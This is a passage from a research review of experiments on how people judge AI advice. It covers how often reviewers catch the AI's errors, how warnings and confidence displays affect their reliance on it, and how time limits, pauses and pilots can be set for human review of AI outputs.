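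The advice still raised accuracy slightly, from about 64% to 65%, because the AI was right in 71% of the disagreements. Following the AI every time would have raised it to 79%.

*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) compared these dermatologists with 244 lay people who judged works of art in a similar experiment. The dermatology figures come from Küper and colleagues' data, so they are not a second test of dermatologists. On the five items with wrong advice, both groups were right about 51% of the time before seeing the advice. Afterward, the lay people were right 34% of the time and the dermatologists 44%.

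Two other experiments give comparable rates. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, gave 400 crowdworkers in the United States two hard reasoning questions from the law school admission test, with advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o that was wrong half the time. The table below uses the 99 people who saw the advice in its ordinary form. In Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, 86 people in Germany decided whether two photographs showed the same man. In one part of the experiment, they answered alone first and saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted theirs. The AI was right on 92.5% of the pairs.

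| Task | People | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skin lesions | Dermatologists | 10% | 14% |
| Works of art | Lay people | 31% | 33% |
| Law school questions | Lay people | 66% | 56% |
| Matching faces | Lay people | 59% | 16% |

(The 59% is worked out from other figures that Kokje and colleagues report. On the law school questions, the last column includes people who swapped one wrong answer for another, which did no harm.)

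Only the people matching faces clearly told correct advice from incorrect. The difference was modest on the law school questions, and the other two experiments found no difference in the right direction.

### Expertise and checkable answers

The simplest explanation is that spotting wrong advice takes much the same knowledge as answering the question. People matching faces were right about 88% of the time before they saw any advice. The dermatologists were right 64% of the time, and people answering the law school questions were right 36% of the time, where guessing would give 20%. If that explanation is right, people are best at noticing the AI's errors on the tasks where they least need its help. The results of the four experiments fit this explanation but can't establish it, because the experiments had different designs.

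Whether people notice a mistake also depends on whether they can check the answer with what is in front of them. Someone who has called two faces a match can look again at the ears or the hairline, and may see the mistake. A second look at a picture of a skin lesion often can't show whether the diagnosis was right, because confirming it takes a biopsy.

Lay people rejected most of the wrong advice they were given on a medical task that they could do themselves. In van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025), *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, participants looked at X-rays alongside a piece of advice and pressed a key to agree or disagree. The researchers had picked the fractures that were easiest to see, which made wrong advice easier to notice. In two experiments with 46 people each, participants agreed with 82–84% of the right advice and 22–26% of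 the wrong advice. These are not switching rates, since participants saw the advice from the start.

Expertise seems to have a different effect, as the dermatologists switched much less often than the lay people judging art, whether the advice was right or wrong. Among the dermatologists, those with more experience reported less trust in the AI, and those who reported less trust switched less often to both right and wrong advice. Neither experience nor trust was associated with better choices about when to switch. Dermatologists with more than five years' experience gained about as little from the advice as the others (1.1 points compared with 0.7).

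Among the people judging art, Liu found that those who did better when the advice was wrong tended to do worse when it was right. A company that selects reviewers by how well they resist planted errors might therefore end up with people who ignore the AI.

Lay people aren't always easy to mislead, though. Liu also reanalyzed an experiment in which 258 people planned trips, and wrong advice lowered their accuracy only from 47.3% to 45.7%. In the raw results, people looked more vulnerable to wrong advice on some of these tasks than on others, but most of that variation was already present in their first answers, before they saw the advice.

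Even when the AI becomes much worse, people may take a while to adjust. In a chess experiment that Liu reanalyzed, the AI's advice was right 80% of the time for the first 20 positions and 20% of the time for the last ten. Just before the change, 70% of people's final moves were good. The share fell to 21% in the next five positions and rose to 33% in the last five. The quality of the moves they chose before seeing the advice hardly changed, so the drop came from following the AI. People had apparently started to notice, but most did not recover within the ten positions.

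### People slow down when the AI disagrees with them

A reviewer can't see directly that the AI is wrong, but can see that it disagrees. That seems to be what people respond to.

In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) had 377 people in the United States look at 160 photographs of faces. For each photograph, participants estimated the probability that the person was over 21, saw an AI's verdict of "over" or "under", and could then revise their estimate. This produced 60,252 pairs of judgments. Participants spent more time on the second judgment when the verdict contradicted the first. When the verdict confirmed a judgment they were already nearly sure of and they left their estimate unchanged, they typically moved on after two seconds.

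In this experiment, slowing down at disagreements meant slowing down mostly when the AI was right. The AI was right on 76% of the photographs, and people's first judgments were right on 62%. Because there were only two possible answers, the more accurate side had to be right in most of the disagreements. Slowing down can still be worthwhile, because every disagreement means that either the person or the AI is wrong. But it doesn't help catch the errors that both of them make.

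Mistakes that people and the AI both make can be a large part of the problem. In the face-matching experiment, people's first answer matched the AI's wrong verdict on about a quarter of the pairs the AI got wrong. They saw no warning on these pairs and had no reason to look again. Showing the verdict only after a disagreement, rather than from the start, reduced the share of all answers in which people accepted wrong advice from 2.1% to 0.9%. But when these shared errors are included, people ended up agreeing with the AI's mistakes on 2.8% of the pairs.

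In their first experiment, Van Maanen and colleagues found that people took 125 milliseconds longer when the advice was wrong. They found no clear difference in the second. The advice was right on about 65% of the X-rays, and people leaned towards agreeing before they had looked at the image. Disagreeing therefore took more evidence and more time, so the delay in the first experiment may have little to do with suspicion.

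In both experiments, people responded more slowly to advice labeled as coming from an AI. They took 90 milliseconds longer than with advice supposedly from other participants, and 47 milliseconds longer than with advice supposedly from radiologists. Van Maanen and colleagues fitted a model of evidence collection to the results. They concluded that people needed more evidence before responding to AI advice, and found no sign that people collected evidence more slowly. So people were a little more cautious with all the AI advice, including the advice that was right.

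### What the extra time achieved

This extra caution helped very little. In the first X-ray experiment, people agreed with right and wrong advice about as often when it was labelled "AI" as when it was labelled "other participants". In the second, the only clear effect of the label was to make people reject more good advice. When the X-ray showed no fracture and the advice was right, they agreed with the AI 88% of the time and with the radiologists 92% of the time. The differences in time were under a tenth of a second, though, in a task that pressed people to answer quickly. Someone reviewing a document for several minutes might use extra time better.

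In the age-guessing experiment, people who took longer after seeing the AI's verdict moved their estimates further towards it, partly because it takes time to choose a new figure and move the slider. How far people moved depended mainly on how strongly the verdict contradicted them. When the AI's verdict was "over", those who had put the chance of "over 21" at 10% or less raised it by 29 percentage points on average. People whose first estimate only slightly favoured the opposite answer to the AI's moved by about 8 points. The pattern was much the same whether the AI was right or wrong.

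This response is odd, because someone who is almost certain has usually seen something in the photograph and should need more persuasion than someone who is unsure. This pattern also means that people yielded most to the AI on the items where they had thought it was most clearly wrong.

Explanations can slow people down without making them more accurate. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people used facts about a student or a worker to predict whether the student would pass a course or whether the worker earned more than a certain amount. They saw a prediction from GPT-4o, either alone or with an explanation that was neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive. People took much longer to answer after the extremely persuasive explanations, even though timing started only when the whole text had appeared.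 They were no more accurate than with the prediction alone.

Explanations made people follow the AI more, and the increase was at least as large for wrong predictions as for right ones. People who saw only the prediction were better at telling right predictions from wrong ones, though this comparison was exploratory. The experiment compared response times between kinds of explanation, so it can't show whether people slowed down when the AI was wrong. Participants found out after every case whether they had been right, which should have made it easier to learn when to doubt the AI.

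Bo and colleagues also found that the people who spent the most time on the AI's advice did not make the best use of it. Besides answering reasoning questions, participants estimated how many beans were in two jars. One group saw GPT-4o's calculation without the final step and had to work out the answer themselves. Relative to the time they took on their own first estimate, they spent nearly twice as long on the advice as people who saw the full calculation. But they moved most of the way to the AI's estimate in 45% of cases where it was better than their own and 45% of cases where it was not. People who saw the full calculation did so in 80% and 61% of cases, respectively.

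People presumably spent the extra minutes on arithmetic, to get an answer out of the advice, and the recorded times don't separate this from time spent checking whether the answer was right. None of these experiments varied how long people looked at the same display, which would be a fairer test of the effect of time itself. Experiments with forced delays come closer to that.

### How well people judge their own checking

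People sometimes sense when the AI is wrong. In the face-matching experiment, they were more confident when they rightly rejected the AI's verdict than when they wrongly accepted or rejected it. In a second experiment by Kokje and colleagues, 77 people saw the AI's verdict on every pair and could press a key to see its rating of how similar the two faces were. They were more suspicious of wrong verdicts, but still asked for the rating on only 20% of them, compared with 12% of right ones. Their overall accuracy was no better than when the rating was always on the screen.

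On the law school questions, people became more confident after wrongly following or wrongly rejecting the advice than after making the right choice. A reviewer's confidence may be worth recording on tasks they do well, but using it to choose which hard reasoning questions get a second reviewer could select the wrong ones.

Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, tried to compare people's confidence in their checking with the results. They surveyed students and staff at a German academic institute in three waves over six months. On the hardest of four math problems, 48% of the answers were right, but people were about 82% confident that the answer was right and about 69% confident that they could prove it. Participants seem to have known that checking was the weaker part, but still overrated it.

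This evidence is thin because each wave had only 21 to 36 volunteers, one problem at each level of difficulty, and no comparison group working without AI. Only people who had used ChatGPT answered the questions about confidence, so the confidence and accuracy figures may not cover exactly the same people. Also, someone who is able to prove an answer may not have checked it. The result is a reason to test reviewers on items with known answers instead of asking them how good they are at checking.

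*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports a larger set of experiments. The researchers asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the color of a team's uniform, and always let them decline to answer. They chose the questions and the language model so that the AI's advice would nearly always be wrong.

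In the first experiment, people declined 36% of the questions when they had no AI and 6% when they could ask one. In a replication, the figures were 44% and 3%. In a later experiment that also measured confidence, average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100 with the AI available, while correct answers fell from 28% to 10%. People also declined fewer questions when the advice appeared automatically (1%, compared with 35% without it).

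The questions were unusual, because people had little to check the advice against and the AI was almost always wrong. An AI that is usually right would give people a better reason to answer. But the result still matters for any process that sends an item to a second reviewer when the first reports doubt, because reviewers who see an AI's answer first may hardly ever report any. Asking reviewers whether they are unsure before they see the AI's answer should avoid the problem.

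People also misjudge how long working with an AI takes. In Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, 401 people predicted how long 24 simple tasks would take, and another 836 did the tasks, either alone or with GPT-4o. The predictions for working alone were accurate on average, but working with the AI took almost a minute longer than predicted. Using the AI saved no time on the easier tasks and about 26 seconds on the harder ones, although people found the work less of an effort with it.

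Reading the AI's answer sometimes slowed people down. On one logic problem, people predicted that the AI would save them more than two minutes, but those who used it took nearly two minutes longer than those who worked alone. GPT-4o's answers to this problem tended to be long and hard to follow. The people who made the predictions were not the ones who were timed, so the study shows that the average forecast was wrong, but not how far any one person misjudged their own time. Timing a few reviews first would still help someone plan how much time to set aside for review.

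### Telling people to be skeptical

A general warning makes people less willing to follow the AI. Whether that helps depends on whether the AI or the person is usually right when they disagree. Suppose a reviewer can't tell right advice from wrong and switches to the AI's answer in half of all disagreements. If the AI is right in 70% of them, the advice adds a net 20 correct answers per 100 disagreements. A warning that halves the switching also halves the amount of wrong advice the reviewer accepts, but it reduces the net gain to 10.

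If the AI is right in only 30% of the disagreements, the same warning halves a loss of 20. Skepticism is therefore most useful on the items that triage sends to people. In the Google DeepMind study, for example, the unaided raters must have been right in most of their disagreements with the AI on those items. But warnings did not stop raters in that study from over-relying on the AI.

A warning would be more useful if it made people better at telling right advice from wrong. Bo and colleagues tested a short reminder to verify the information, shown under each piece of advice, and two other changes to the display. These are the results for the law school questions.

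| What people saw | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advice only | 66% | 56% |
| Advice and a reminder to verify it | 71% | 44% |
| Advice with uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| An argument that didn't state the answer | 58% | 37% |

The one-sentence reminder is the only change that reduced both kinds of mistake, and it took people hardly any extra time. It was also the only condition in which people who followed the AI gained less confidence when the advice was wrong than when it was right. These results are encouraging, but the reminder didn't clearly help on the bean-counting task, and one success in about a dozen comparisons of this kind could be luck. Each person also saw the reminder only four times, and Bo and colleagues expect people to start ignoring a warning that never changes.

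Liu reanalyzed an experiment in which 249 people solved logical reasoning problems with an AI, some of them after a tutorial. Among people who had misjudged their own performance, the tutorial made their estimates more accurate, but it made no clear difference to how often they were right when the AI was wrong.

Paying people for correct answers works a little better than giving them advice, at least in the film experiments. In one, Marcoccia and colleagues paid people 10 cents for each right answer, took away 10 cents for each wrong one, and reminded them of this before every question. Among people who could ask the AI, correct answers rose from 11% to 16%, and the share of questions they declined to answer rose from 2% to 8%. People with the same incentives and no AI declined 41% and got 27% right. The incentives made people ask the AI less often, but people still asked it about most questions.

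### Showing how sure the AI is

Telling people how accurate the AI is overall doesn't help them find its errors. Kovach and colleagues told half their participants the AI's true accuracy and reminded them of its reliability with every verdict. After seeing the verdicts, these people were right 66.3% of the time, compared with 66.1% for those who knew nothing about the AI. Both groups would have done better if they had always followed the AI.

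Information can point to errors only if it differs between items. The highlighting that Bo and colleagues tested did, because it marked the words to which GPT-4o had assigned a low probability. But a word can have a low probability because several other words would have worked just as well, so the marks don't necessarily show where the reasoning is weak. People who saw the highlighting followed wrong advice less often and, judging by the numbers, right advice less often too. They also thought the advice was less accurate and less helpful.

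Calibrated confidence figures for each item have worked better. They raised people's accuracy by about three points in the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues. But such figures can point people only to errors the AI is unsure about. When the AI is confident and wrong, a high figure gives people a reason to look less closely, and people in that experiment spent less time on the statements the AI was confident about.

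## Time limits and pauses set item by item

Reviewers don't reliably slow down when the AI is wrong, so whoever runs the review may want to set times for each item. The options are a minimum time (a floor), a maximum time (a cap), and a suggested time, which appears on the screen as a target but isn't enforced.

| Limit | Failure it addresses | Failure it can cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Floor | Accepting the AI's answer without checking it | Wasted time on easy items, irritation |
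| Cap | Long deliberation with little to gain | Accepting the AI's answer for lack of time |
| Suggested time | A slow pace over the whole batch | Rushing items that need longer |

The cut-off experiment by Oud and colleagues suggests that time caps can help with close choices, but its participants had no AI help. A reviewer who runs out of time with the AI's answer on the screen can just accept it, so a cap can also cause over-reliance.

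The simplest time limit is the same for every item. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment in which people judged listings with AI advice, participants had to spend at least 20 seconds on each listing. A uniform minimum like this requires as much time for an obvious item as for a doubtful one, a problem that limits set item by item should avoid.

### More time against planted errors

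Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) ran the most direct test of such limits in *Deciding Fast and Slow*. They studied anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees, and asked whether more time helps people move away from an AI's answer when it is wrong.

In the first experiment, 47 people predicted whether students would pass a class, based on ten facts such as past failures, absences and weekly study hours. Participants also saw a simple statistical model's prediction. They first practised on 15 students and learned the right answer each time. The researchers told them that the model was 85% accurate, which was true for those 15 students but not for the 36 in the test. For eight of the 36, the researchers reversed a correct prediction, which lowered the model's accuracy in the test to 58%.

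Each question lasted 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds. People could click an answer early, but they couldn't move on until the time was up. When asked afterwards how often they had used all the time, 15 people said frequently, 24 said occasionally, and 8 said rarely or never.

People disagreed with the reversed predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% of the time when they had 25. A line fitted through all four limits rises by one percentage point per second, but the true slope could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 1.8 points. The extra time also seems to have helped less than the exponential curve would predict, since on that curve someone who catches 48% of errors in 10 seconds catches about 80% in 25.

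The reversed predictions were probably easier to catch than the model's own mistakes. For those eight students, the facts pointed to the right answer, which is why the model had predicted correctly before the researchers reversed its predictions. When the model made its own mistakes, the facts it used pointed to the wrong answer, so looking at them for longer might not have helped anyone.

### When more time could lower accuracy

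To decide where extra time should go, Rastogi and colleagues split accuracy into two parts. Let q be the error risk, g the chance that the person agrees with the AI when it is right, and b the chance that the person agrees when it is wrong. With only two possible answers, the person is right with probability

(1 − q)·g + q·(1 − b).

(When the paper adds time to this formula, it leaves out the "1 −" before b. This must be a misprint, because agreeing with wrong answers would then raise accuracy. The appendix has it right.)

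If more time makes people more independent of the AI, g and b both fall, which lowers accuracy on the items the AI got right and raises it on the items it got wrong. In the experiment, b fell from 52% to 33% on the planted errors. On items with a 40% error risk, that 19-point fall raises overall accuracy as long as g falls by less than about 13 points. The limit drops to 3.4 points on items with a 15% risk and 0.4 points on items with a 2% risk.

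Rastogi and colleagues therefore propose giving the minimum allowed time to items on which the AI is confident, and all the remaining time to the others. They prove that this is the best plan of its kind. The proof is very short because it assumes that extra time never lowers accuracy on low-confidence items and never raises it on high-confidence items. Moving a second from a high-confidence item to a low-confidence one then can't reduce accuracy, so no plan can do better than moving as many seconds as possible.

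The reason given for the assumption is that someone with no time copies the AI, while someone with plenty of time relies on their own judgment. If people are less accurate than the AI on items where it is confident, more time makes them less accurate on those items. This could be true of predicting a student's result, where there is nothing to look up. But a reviewer checking a date against a source doesn't usually become less accurate by reading on.

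The first experiment by Rastogi and colleagues gives the assumption little support. People disagreed with the unmodified predictions about 10% of the time at all four limits, so extra time apparently didn't make them reject more of the AI's correct answers. If extra time helps even slightly on confident items too, the best plan is no longer obvious and has to be calculated with something like the allocation formula. Rastogi and colleagues also advise against setting the minimum to zero in practice, in case the AI's confidence is badly calibrated.

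### Testing the plan

The second experiment tested the plan on 479 people. This time the AI used only seven of the ten facts, so people had information it lacked. The researchers again described the AI as 85% accurate, although it was right on only 60% of the 40 test questions. On half the questions, the AI gave its prediction a probability of at least 75%, which counted as high confidence.

One group worked without the AI. The other groups saw its predictions and had an average of 17.5 seconds per question, with the time divided between questions in different ways. The last group also saw whether the AI's confidence was "low" or "high", which was given as the reason for each question's time limit.

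| Group | Seconds, low-confidence items | Seconds, high-confidence items | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on low-confidence AI errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People alone | 25 | 25 | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| Constant time | 17.5 | 17.5 | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| Random time | 10 or 25 | 10 or 25 | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| Confidence-based time | 25 | 10 | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| Confidence-based time, reason shown | 25 | 10 | 61.9% | 43.8% |

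The time plans made no clear difference to overall accuracy. People with the AI did about as well as people alone in 30% less time, but they did so under every plan, including constant time.

The last column shows the clearest effect. When the AI was wrong and had low confidence, people who saw the reason for the longer time limit were right 43.8% of the time. Their lead over the other groups with AI is unlikely to be due to chance, but they were 18 percentage points behind people who never saw the AI's answer.

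No group saw the AI's confidence under constant time, so we can't tell how much of this improvement came from the time rather than the reason. The label "low" may have been enough to make people doubt the prediction. Comparing constant time with confidence-based time without the reason does isolate the effect of time. In that comparison, an extra 7.5 seconds went with an improvement of only 1.1 points, which could easily be chance. Based on the slope from the first experiment, the expected improvement was 7.5 points. One likely explanation for the gap is that these errors were the AI's own and not planted.

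The confidence-based plan also had an unexpected effect on the questions with short limits, which were those where the AI was confident. People agreed with 84% of the AI's high-confidence predictions under this plan, compared with 88% under constant or random time. Rastogi and colleagues suggest that people had come to distrust the AI because the long limits came only with predictions it was unsure about, half of which were wrong, so people spent most of their time on its least reliable predictions. The researchers thought of this explanation after seeing the results, but such distrust is a plausible risk for any plan that gives more time to doubtful items. Showing people the reason for the limit seemed to reduce the problem.

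### Is it a bias to follow the AI?

In *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, the economist Collins (2025) objects to these experiments because the participants had good reason to follow the AI. The researchers had told them that it was 85% accurate, and the practice questions confirmed this, so they could reasonably believe the figure. People who trust a figure like that will sometimes follow the AI into a mistake, and they could avoid this completely only by ignoring the AI. Collins would call the AI's answer a prior, or starting belief, shaped by the stated accuracy.

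The other half of Collins's objection is that, across the groups, whatever made people follow fewer of the AI's wrong predictions also made them follow fewer of its right ones. This is a drawback because people who saw the predictions did better than people alone when the AI was right, although they did worse when it was wrong.

The published figures allow a rough check of this. The AI was right on 70% of the high-confidence questions and 60% of all 40, so it must have been wrong on about half of the low-confidence ones, or ten questions. On those ten, the group that saw the reason beat the constant-time group by 7.4 points, which should have put it nearly 1.9 points ahead overall. It led by only 0.4 points, so it seems to have lost most of that gain on the other 30 questions.

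Collins also doubts the first experiment. The paper reports a single statistical test, and its result is barely statistically significant. The researchers hadn't announced in advance how they would analyse the results, and the data aren't public. Collins finds the 10% disagreement on unmodified predictions too low to believe and suspects an error in the chart. If the chart is wrong, the best evidence that extra time does no harm on correct predictions is unreliable.

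Some of the results hold despite these objections. People with more time overrode more of the planted errors, though the size of the effect is very uncertain. Someone setting time limits doesn't need to know whether the people with less time were biased or just sensible. The experiment is also still relevant despite the false accuracy figure, because reviewers in ordinary work may hear that an AI is better than it is, particularly if the figure comes from easier material than they are reviewing.

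But the experiments don't show that dividing time by AI confidence raises overall accuracy. Their AI was also no more accurate than the people using it. Collins points out that AI usually outperforms people on statistical predictions like these, and that people then tend to lose accuracy by overriding it too often. With an AI that really was 85% accurate, a longer limit would need to lower agreement with wrong answers almost six times as much as agreement with right ones to keep overall accuracy from falling.

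### Pausing when trust is high

A limit can also depend on the reviewer's state of mind. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) triggers a pause based on how much the person trusts the AI at that moment.

Participants answered 30 questions each. For each question, they gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and could then change their own. After learning who had been right, they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10, and this rating predicted what they did next. Among doctors diagnosing patients from lists of symptoms, those with high trust accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when these contradicted their own, compared with 8% at lower levels of trust. Those with low trust rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% at higher levels.

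One study tested pauses on science questions, with about 30 people in each group. If someone's trust was above 8, they were asked to consider the advice carefully and had to wait 10 seconds before giving a final answer. This reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy. If trust was below 5, the screen showed a message for 10 seconds saying the AI was thinking, then revealed its answer. That didn't help, so a delay seems to work only if people have something to consider while they wait.

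No group had to pause on every question, so the experiment shows that a pause can help people whose trust is high, but not that pausing only at high trust is better than pausing every time. Srinivasan and Thomason did compare the two approaches for explanations. They found that arguments against the AI's answer helped more when shown only at high trust than when shown on every question, possibly because people stop paying attention to something they always see.

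The method would be hard to use in ordinary review. Reviewers would have to report their trust after every item, and they seldom find out immediately whether they were right. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from things like the AI's recent accuracy, but the best of five methods had a correlation of only 0.51 with reported trust, and all of them were poor at detecting moments of high or low trust. A pause triggered by trust also doesn't depend on the item. A ten-second pause is mostly wasted on an item the AI is almost certainly right about, however much the reviewer trusts the AI, so it might make sense to pause only when trust is high and AI confidence is low. The experiment did not test that combination.

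### Waits of one or two seconds

Very short minimum waits can prevent careless mistakes in quick work. In *Pause before action*, Shirasuna, Kagawa and Honda (2025) showed 123 people in Japan grids of black and white squares and asked whether more than half the squares were black. Each person judged 360 grids without AI. For some people, the grid was visible from the start but the answer buttons appeared only after 1 or 2.5 seconds.

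| Wait | Accuracy, hard grids | Accuracy, easy grids |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 67.1% | 91.1% |
| 1 second | 75.2% | 99.0% |
| 2.5 seconds | 77.5% | 99.3% |

A one-second wait removed nearly 90% of the errors on the easy grids. People can evidently judge these grids almost perfectly, so most of the errors made without a wait were probably hasty clicks.

The one-second wait also took little time for each extra correct answer. It raised accuracy on the hard grids by eight points, so even if it added a full second to every judgment, each extra correct answer took about 12 seconds. Adding another 1.5 seconds to the wait gained only 2.3 points, which could be chance, and at that rate each extra correct answer would take over a minute. People rated their irritation at 42 out of 100 with the longer wait, compared with 29 with the shorter one. In a follow-up, people with a one-second wait were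 no more irritated than people with none.

Shirasuna and colleagues suggest this kind of wait for people who label data for machine learning. It would suit simple labeling tasks, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a dog. One second is far too short to affect how someone checks a long answer, and the researchers expect the best wait to be longer for complex tasks.

Slow answers within each group were also less accurate. The researchers interpret this as a sign that there is a best length of time to think, but that doesn't follow, because the harder grids may have taken longer. The differences between the groups are much better evidence, because people were randomly assigned to wait or not.

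### Working against a clock

Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues tested a suggested time in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2024). Participants had 20 minutes to treat as many imaginary aliens as they could. Each alien was a logic puzzle with a best medicine, worth one point, and sometimes a second-best one, worth half a point. An AI's recommendations averaged 0.70 points.

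Half of the 316 people in the main experiment saw two countdowns, one for the whole session and one from 60 seconds for each alien. The 60-second clock turned orange, then red, and then went negative, but people could take as long as they wanted. Some people saw the AI's recommendation at the start, and others saw it only after giving their own answer. In the table, over-reliance is the share of the AI's wrong or second-best recommendations that people gave as their final answer.

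| AI's recommendation | Clocks | Average score | Seconds per alien | Over-reliance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | No | 0.66 | 86 | |
| None | Yes | 0.51 | 44 | |
| Shown first | No | 0.77 | 76 | 41% |
| Shown first | Yes | 0.74 | 41 | 59% |
| Shown after own answer | No | 0.79 | 79 | 36% |
| Shown after own answer | Yes | 0.76 | 55 | 44% |

The clocks made everyone faster, but they also raised over-reliance from 41% to 59% among people who saw the recommendation first. The average score fell only slightly because the AI was usually right, so copying it more often was a reasonable way to save time. At these averages, someone who saw the recommendation first would earn about 22 points in 20 minutes with the clocks and 12 without, but would also lose nearly eight points to mistakes instead of fewer than four. The clocks are therefore worth using to clear a backlog of harmless items,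 but not when each mistake has serious consequences.

When given a time limit or a suggested time, people who had to answer before seeing the AI's recommendation were slower but relied on it less. If a review needs either, asking for the reviewer's own answer first may therefore offset some of the resulting over-reliance.

An earlier version of the experiment switched the clocks on and off for the same 159 people. After working with the clocks, people kept up much the same pace once the clocks disappeared. A suggested time may therefore continue to affect reviewers after a manager removes it.

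Swaroop and colleagues also split people into two halves by how much they over-relied on the AI. Most people stayed in the same half from the first ten minutes to the last ten, so over-reliance looks like a fairly stable habit. Personality questionnaires predicted it poorly, though. Testing reviewers on a few items with known AI errors would probably identify those who over-rely better than a questionnaire would.

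The half of participants who habitually over-relied on the AI gained the most from answering before they saw its recommendation. Under time pressure, they scored 55% on hard puzzles when they saw the recommendation at the start and 70% when they saw it after answering. The other half scored about the same either way but took longer when they had to answer first. This suggests slowing down only the reviewers who over-rely on the AI, and only on hard items. But the comparison was exploratory and used small subgroups, and nobody has yet assigned limits this way and measured the result.

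### Does a cap always increase reliance?

An enforced time limit had a smaller effect on experts. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. Half of the images had a 10-second countdown.

The experts' reliance on the AI rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it, on a scale where 0 means ignoring the AI and 1 means adopting its estimate. The AI's estimates were good enough on average that this did little harm. The countdown increased the experts' average error from 13.6 to 15.3 percentage points when they worked alone, but only from 11.7 to 12.2 when they had the AI.

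Rosbach and colleagues also counted how often experts moved from the right side of a clinically important threshold to the wrong side after wrong advice. This happened in 19 of 280 estimates with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it. In these cases, the final estimates were further from the truth with the countdown (28 points compared with 19), but 19 cases are too few to be sure of the difference.

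Researchers disagree about how consistently time pressure increases reliance on AI. *Offloading Score* (2026), which proposes a measure of this reliance, calls the evidence for an increase robust. Rosbach and colleagues call the findings mixed and cite one study in which people relied on automation less when time was short.

The effect of a time limit on reliance may depend partly on where in the process the limit falls. Swaroop and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Cao and colleagues in which people answered, saw the AI's answer and could then revise their own. Giving them less time to revise usually reduced their reliance on the AI. This makes sense if people who run out of time keep the answer they already have, which is the AI's only if they haven't formed their own.

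### Limits by item in current review work

Time limits that vary by item still seem to be untested in published research on code review or the rating of AI outputs. The nearest examples from 2026 are methods for choosing which items people see and untested proposals to spend extra effort on risky items.

At Meta, the number of code changes per developer rose by 51% in a year, mostly because of AI agents, and a smaller share of changes received timely review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) describes a system that estimates the risk of each change and approves low-risk ones after automatic checks. The system triages changes but doesn't limit the time reviewers spend on the rest.

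*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that reviewers should face more obstacles on risky changes than on safe ones. For example, the screen could delay showing the AI's verdict or require reviewers to give a reason based on evidence before they approve. Researchers call such obstacles cognitive forcing functions. The book's argument for them relies on experiments outside software, and it warns that experienced reviewers may learn to type meaningless reasons.

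Forcing people to think doesn't always work either. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three such interventions failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that the interventions that reduce over-reliance most are often the most frustrating.

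Setting a minimum time for each item doesn't guarantee that reviewers pay attention to it. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines, yet the time before they completed a review became three and a half times as long. Much of that time was probably spent waiting in a queue. A minimum time counted from an item's arrival would not have helped these reviewers.

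Extra time may not reduce over-reliance even when people spend it on the item. In the study by Jain and colleagues, an accuracy bonus made raters slower but did not stop over-reliance.

### Setting limits from a pilot

The times in these experiments range from one second to a minute and were suited to their particular tasks, so anyone reviewing other material needs to measure their own. A pilot needs items with reliable answers, grouped by the AI's confidence. It should assign time limits at random so that the hardest items don't all get the most time. Giving different limits to different reviewers is also safer, because people who have worked under a time limit may keep working quickly after it is removed.

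At each limit, the pilot should record how many of the AI's errors reviewers correct and how many of its correct judgments they wrongly change. Suppose the results are as follows and, for simplicity, are the same in every confidence group. The last three columns show the number of errors corrected minus the number of correct judgments wrongly changed, per 100 items.

| Minutes | Errors corrected | Correct judgments spoiled | Net gain, 2% risk | Net gain, 15% risk | Net gain, 40% risk |
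| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40% | 1.0% | −0.2 | 5.2 | 15.4 |
| 2 | 60% | 1.5% | −0.3 | 7.7 | 23.1 |
| 4 | 75% | 2.0% | −0.5 | 9.6 | 28.8 |

Reviewing items with a 2% risk does slightly more harm than good at every time limit, so they should get no time apart from audits. Time for the other items should depend on what another minute achieves. Raising the limit from two minutes to four gains nearly three judgments per 100 extra minutes on items with a 40% risk, but fewer than one on items with a 15% risk.

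In the running example, capping review at four minutes for each of the ten riskiest items and two minutes for each of the next 20 would take at most 80 of the 100 minutes. It would correct about 4.4 judgments, compared with 2.4 if every item got one minute. The other 20 minutes could go to random audits of the 70 safe items.

A reviewer who reaches the time limit on a high-stakes item without an answer needs an option besides guessing or accepting the AI's answer, and the obvious one is to escalate the item.

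A minimum review time needs to be tested separately, by comparing reviewers who can finish early with reviewers who must stay until the time is up. The minimum is worth keeping only if the second group corrects enough additional errors to justify the extra time it spends on items without errors. A sensible first value is the time it takes to read the item once.

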